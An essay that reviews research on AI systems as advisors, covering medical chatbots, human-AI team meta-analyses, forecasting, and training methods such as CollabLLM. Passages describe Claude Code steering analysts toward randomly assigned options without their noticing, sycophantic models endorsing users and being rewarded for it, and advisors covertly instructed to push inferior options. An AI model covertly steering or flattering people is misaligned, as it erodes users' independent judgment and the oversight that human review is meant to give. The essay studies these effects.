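In medicine, how well an AI judges cases can have almost no bearing on how well it advises people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios to act out, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

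The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Chose the right course of action when given the whole scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They did no better than people without a model at choosing a course of action, and they did worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model.

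The models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69 percent of the time in conversation. This drop of about 26 points occurred because the model didn't get the facts or didn't use them well. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer, so more than half of the total loss came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

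Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

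Participants were bad at picking out the right condition even when the model had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The model that seemed best alone wasn't reliably the best with people. Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when working alone and the best at mentioning them in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant ones. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but scores on a standard medical exam were also a poor guide to how well users did. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while its users scored below 20 percent on the scenario.

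This is about as clear a failure of "in step" as one could expect. However, the participants were role-playing, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues say that newer models would probably do better on medical tests, but that it is unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap would widen. Newer models might well ask more questions, which would help with the first loss but not necessarily the second.

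Doctors know which symptoms matter, but in one trial they too gained little from access to an AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result from clinics in Nairobi. It describes a tool built on GPT-4o that checks clinicians' notes as they write them and warns, unprompted, of possible mistakes. In a comparison of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. A model from the same family had failed to help the public in the UK. The users and tasks were different,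 so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the way an AI gives advice can matter as much as its knowledge.

### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Whether AI advice helps depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

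The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Adding a person to an AI that was already better produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. So as AI judgment improves, the AI will outperform people on more decisions, and on those decisions people who take its advice will still gain something but do worse than the AI would by itself.

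A person who overrules a more accurate AI can make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI is right about 80 students in 100 and a dean is right about 70. If the dean uses their own judgment on a random fifth of the cases and follows the AI on the rest, about $0.8\times 80+0.2\times 70=78$ decisions will be right, which is more than the dean would get alone but fewer than the AI would. To beat 80, the dean has to overrule the AI mostly when it is wrong. If the dean is right about 12 of the 20 students the AI misjudges, and overrules it only in those 12 cases, 92 decisions will be right.

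Knowing that the AI is generally more accurate doesn't help with this selection. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes earlier theorems showing that a rule for combining a human and an AI generally can't beat both if it uses only their overall accuracies. The dean needs some sign of whether the AI or their own judgment is right about this student. Giving that sign is partly the advisor's job, because an advisor can identify the facts behind its forecast and where the dean might know better.

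The evidence that AI advice helps is stronger in forecasting, but it is less clear that good judgment is the reason. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast future events with the help of a language model. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the methods of superforecasters. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. The control group used an older model that didn't give forecasts.

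Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the good forecaster and the deliberately bad one, improved users' accuracy by between 24 and 28 percent compared with the control group. If better judgment passed straight through to users, the bad one should have helped much less. Without one unusual question that strongly affected the results, the good one improved accuracy by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent. But that analysis wasn't planned in advance, and the whole test used only a few questions. The results are weak evidence that some of the difference in quality reached users, and somewhat better evidence that people gain from talking to a capable model even when its forecasts are poor. They may, for example, think of considerations they would have missed.

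Both works predate current models, and AI forecasters that were well behind the best humans have since caught up with them. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, forecasters with AI advice should now often do better than those without it but worse than the AI alone.

### A skill that belongs to the user

Some people get much more than others out of the same model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied 667 people who answered questions alone and with an AI, to see whether those who did best with the AI were simply those who did best alone.

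They used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In simplified form, let $s$ be a person's ability alone, $c$ their ability to work with an AI, $a$ the ability of the AI and $d$ the difficulty of a question. Then

$$P(\text{right alone})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}},\qquad P(\text{right with AI})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+a-d)}}.$$

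Suppose two people each have a 50 percent chance of answering a question alone, with $s=d=0$ for both. If the AI's ability is 1 and their collaborative abilities are 0.5 and −0.5, their chances with the AI are 82 and 62 percent. The same model raises one person's chance by 32 percentage points and the other's by 12, a difference that testing each person alone would not have revealed.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the statistical results, reports that a model with two separate human abilities predicts people's answers better than a model with one, by about five times the standard error of the improvement. It also reports that people who gained more from working with the AI on questions it can solve also gained more on questions it can't, with a correlation of 0.80. This rules out the simplest explanation, that good collaborators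 just hand the question to the AI, because doing so would help only on questions the AI can solve.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks, predicted collaborative ability. People who were better at this did better with the AI but no better alone. For people at zero on the measure, the AI's estimated benefit was about zero, although the margin of error allowed for a moderate benefit or harm. This fits the medical conversations, in which people often didn't realise what information the model needed. The link with theory of mind is a correlation, so teaching people to take the AI's perspective might not help them.

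If training people to use AI advice did help, it would be an unusually good investment for someone worried that improving an AI advisor's judgment also improves autonomous agents. The training would help a dean get more from an existing forecaster without helping an agent that works alone.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the field they were working in. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The study was observational, so it can't show that expertise caused the difference. Knowing who made a decision also doesn't show where the preference behind it came from.

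### Fifty analysts and a coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts who all had experience estimating cause and effect from data.

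Each analyst worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offers farms an advisory service, and the analyst had to estimate how much the service raises productivity and recommend whether to expand it or end it. On the way, the analyst had to make four choices that competent people could reasonably make either way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them. The analyst could:

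- measure productivity as the yield per hectare or the yield for each unit of operating cost
- compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences
- estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the whole membership
- count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the paper, the agent was also told not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly went against its option.

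On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen it 50 percent of the time.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's lean |
|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | 72 percentage points |
| Choosing a final recommendation | 17 points (not statistically significant) |
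| Recommending a policy that didn't fit the analyst's own estimate | 23 points (not statistically significant) |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | 53 points |

The 72 points and the 86 percent describe the same result. Analysts chose an option about 86 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 percent when the agent favoured the other one, a difference of 72 points.

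The smaller effect on the final recommendation offers limited reassurance, because each of the four earlier choices could move the productivity estimate by several points, and the cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. In an unplanned further analysis, the randomly assigned leans on those four choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can therefore strongly influence a conclusion through earlier analytical choices, without arguing for it.

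Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. KIberblick reports that none of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, and that those who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

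Timing is part of the explanation. In 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst still switched 60 percent of the time.

The trial has important limits. It used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, they had told the agent to take sides. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. In 91 percent of test runs, it chose the same five options, so analysts at many organisations who use the same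 model could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### When the advisor in effect decides

Suppose an analyst adopts the agent's option with probability $\theta$ and otherwise chooses as they would have done anyway. Since the agent's option comes from a coin flip, the analyst's own choice matches it half the time. The share of matching choices is then

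$$\theta+\tfrac12(1-\theta)=0.86,\quad\text{which gives}\quad\theta=0.72.$$

This $\theta$ is the adherence rate from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, in which the best plan is always the best advice at 100 percent adherence.

Much of the difference between advisors and agents disappears as adherence approaches that level. Better AI judgment then improves people's decisions nearly as much as it would improve a competent agent's, and the AI's mistakes harm them nearly as much. A human who adopts nearly every choice, repeats the AI's reasons and believes the decision was their own is not an independent check on errors, though such a check is often why people prefer advisors. An organisation that had a dean sign each decision would still face most of the risks of using an agent, even if the AI were only an advisor on paper.

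However, the adherence rate of 72 percent comes from choices with no wrong answer. An analyst who doesn't care much whether to count farms equally may reasonably let the agent decide, but might still resist an obvious mistake. Besides advising, Claude Code wrote and ran the analysis, so accepting its preference took no effort, while rejecting it meant asking for something else. The participants in the medical study had to extract an answer from a conversation and write it down themselves, and they often failed to take even correct suggestions. Adherence seems to depend a lot on whether the AI's choice is the default.

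Following the agent may also have improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 6 percent of the analyses done with AI had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes compared with 90. But only 11 people worked without AI, so 55 percent is about six people. The 11 had also chosen to work without it, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), another Chinese report, and may have differed from the others in many ways. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the AI helped with the parts of the work that have right answers. In the other parts, its influence made the analysts' work less their own, though not wrong.

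Expertise may protect people better against an AI's errors than against its preferences. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science skills used the same AI agent on a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and so finished less. By contrast, IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. One possible reason is that experts who check an agent's work can find an invalid step but will see nothing wrong with a defensible choice.

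People may not notice the quality of an AI's judgment even when they hand over the whole decision. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold real goods for participants, who couldn't intervene once trading began. In two of the four runs, the researchers randomly assigned people either Opus, the stronger model, or Haiku, the weaker one. Opus got better prices. Yet according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Of the 28 people who had both models in different runs, 11 preferred the run with Haiku.

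Here better judgment improved the outcome because no person stood between the model and the result. In the medical study, the model's judgment was good, but users didn't benefit. The tasks are different, so this contrast can't establish that agents always gain more than advisors. But it fits the "no advantage" claim and is a reason to ask whether developers can improve the step between the model's judgment and the user's outcome.

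### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Many of the failures in the medical conversations began with a reply that was reasonable given what the user had said so far. Developers usually train models by rewarding each reply on its own, and a complete, confident answer to a vague question tends to look better than a clarifying question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tried to change this in *CollabLLM*, which rewards a reply for what happens in the rest of the conversation.

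During training, the model produces a possible reply $m$. Another language model then plays the user and continues the conversation from there, several times over. The reward is the average result of these simulated conversations:

$$R(m)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest of conversation}\,\mid\,m}\bigl[\text{success at the user's goal}+\text{quality of interaction}-\text{cost of length}\bigr].$$

The simulated user has a goal that the model being trained can't see, such as getting a particular document. A program or another model scores how close the result comes to this goal. A penalty for length stops the model from asking endless questions.

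Suppose a dean asks the model whether to support a student. In this made-up example, an immediate recommendation scores 0.8 as a reply, while asking how bad it would be to miss a student who later drops out scores only 0.4. But if the recommendation leads to several rounds of correction and a poor decision, it might score 0.5 overall, compared with 0.9 for the question if that leads to a good decision. The question would then earn the higher reward under the new scheme, so the model learns to ask how much each outcome matters when that is likely to help.

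Wu and colleagues applied the method to a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and tested it with simulated users on document writing, coding and mathematics. It did 18.5 percent better than their baselines at the tasks on average and 46.3 percent better on interactivity, as judged by language models. They then had 201 people write documents with an AI. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

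This is good evidence that developers can train a model to work better with people without first making it more knowledgeable. It is weaker evidence that people then make better decisions, because the tests with real people were about writing, and satisfied users aren't necessarily well advised.

The method also depends heavily on the simulated user. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more than the real ones. The simulated patients' scores were unrelated to real people's scores on naming conditions and only weakly related on choosing a course of action. A model trained with such patients would get a lot of practice with people who describe their symptoms well and recognise a correct suggestion. Training with more realistic users, including forgetful and stubborn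 ones, might fix this, but developers would need data on real conversations to know how such users behave.

### Rewarding approval

Rewarding a model whenever users say they liked its reply would be much cheaper, but people tend to like agreement. Suppose the dean thinks a student will probably be fine, while the advisor correctly puts the risk of dropping out at 25 percent. At the college's original costs, withholding support has an expected cost of 250, and giving it 75. If deans approve of 80 percent of replies that agree with them and 50 percent of replies that don't, training on approval teaches the advisor to agree, which costs the college an expected 175 more for each such student.

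In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing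 to use it again, so a company that trains its advisor on these ratings would reward worse advice.

People's approval is a poor signal of good advice, even when the advisor does something worse than flatter them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer such an option by about five to eight times. Between 76 and 87 percent of people still called these advisors helpful, compared with 87 to 98 percent for a neutral advisor. The ratings differed, but far too weakly for a developer to rely on them.

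A longer horizon doesn't solve this problem. If CollabLLM rewarded the user's approval at the end of the conversation, the model could learn to seek that approval throughout. The method avoids this to the extent that it scores results against the user's goal. This is easy for a document that already exists, but hard for a decision whose consequences take years to appear. For dropout decisions, a college could eventually check which students left, but not what would have happened if it had decided differently.

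CollabLLM's gains also don't show whether agents would benefit, because Wu and colleagues tested the model working with a user and didn't measure whether it got better or worse at completing long tasks alone. It could have improved, since an agent that recognises what its instructions leave out will make fewer bad assumptions. But a model that has learned to ask the dean how serious it is to miss a student who will drop out might also stop halfway through an overnight run and wait until morning for the answer.
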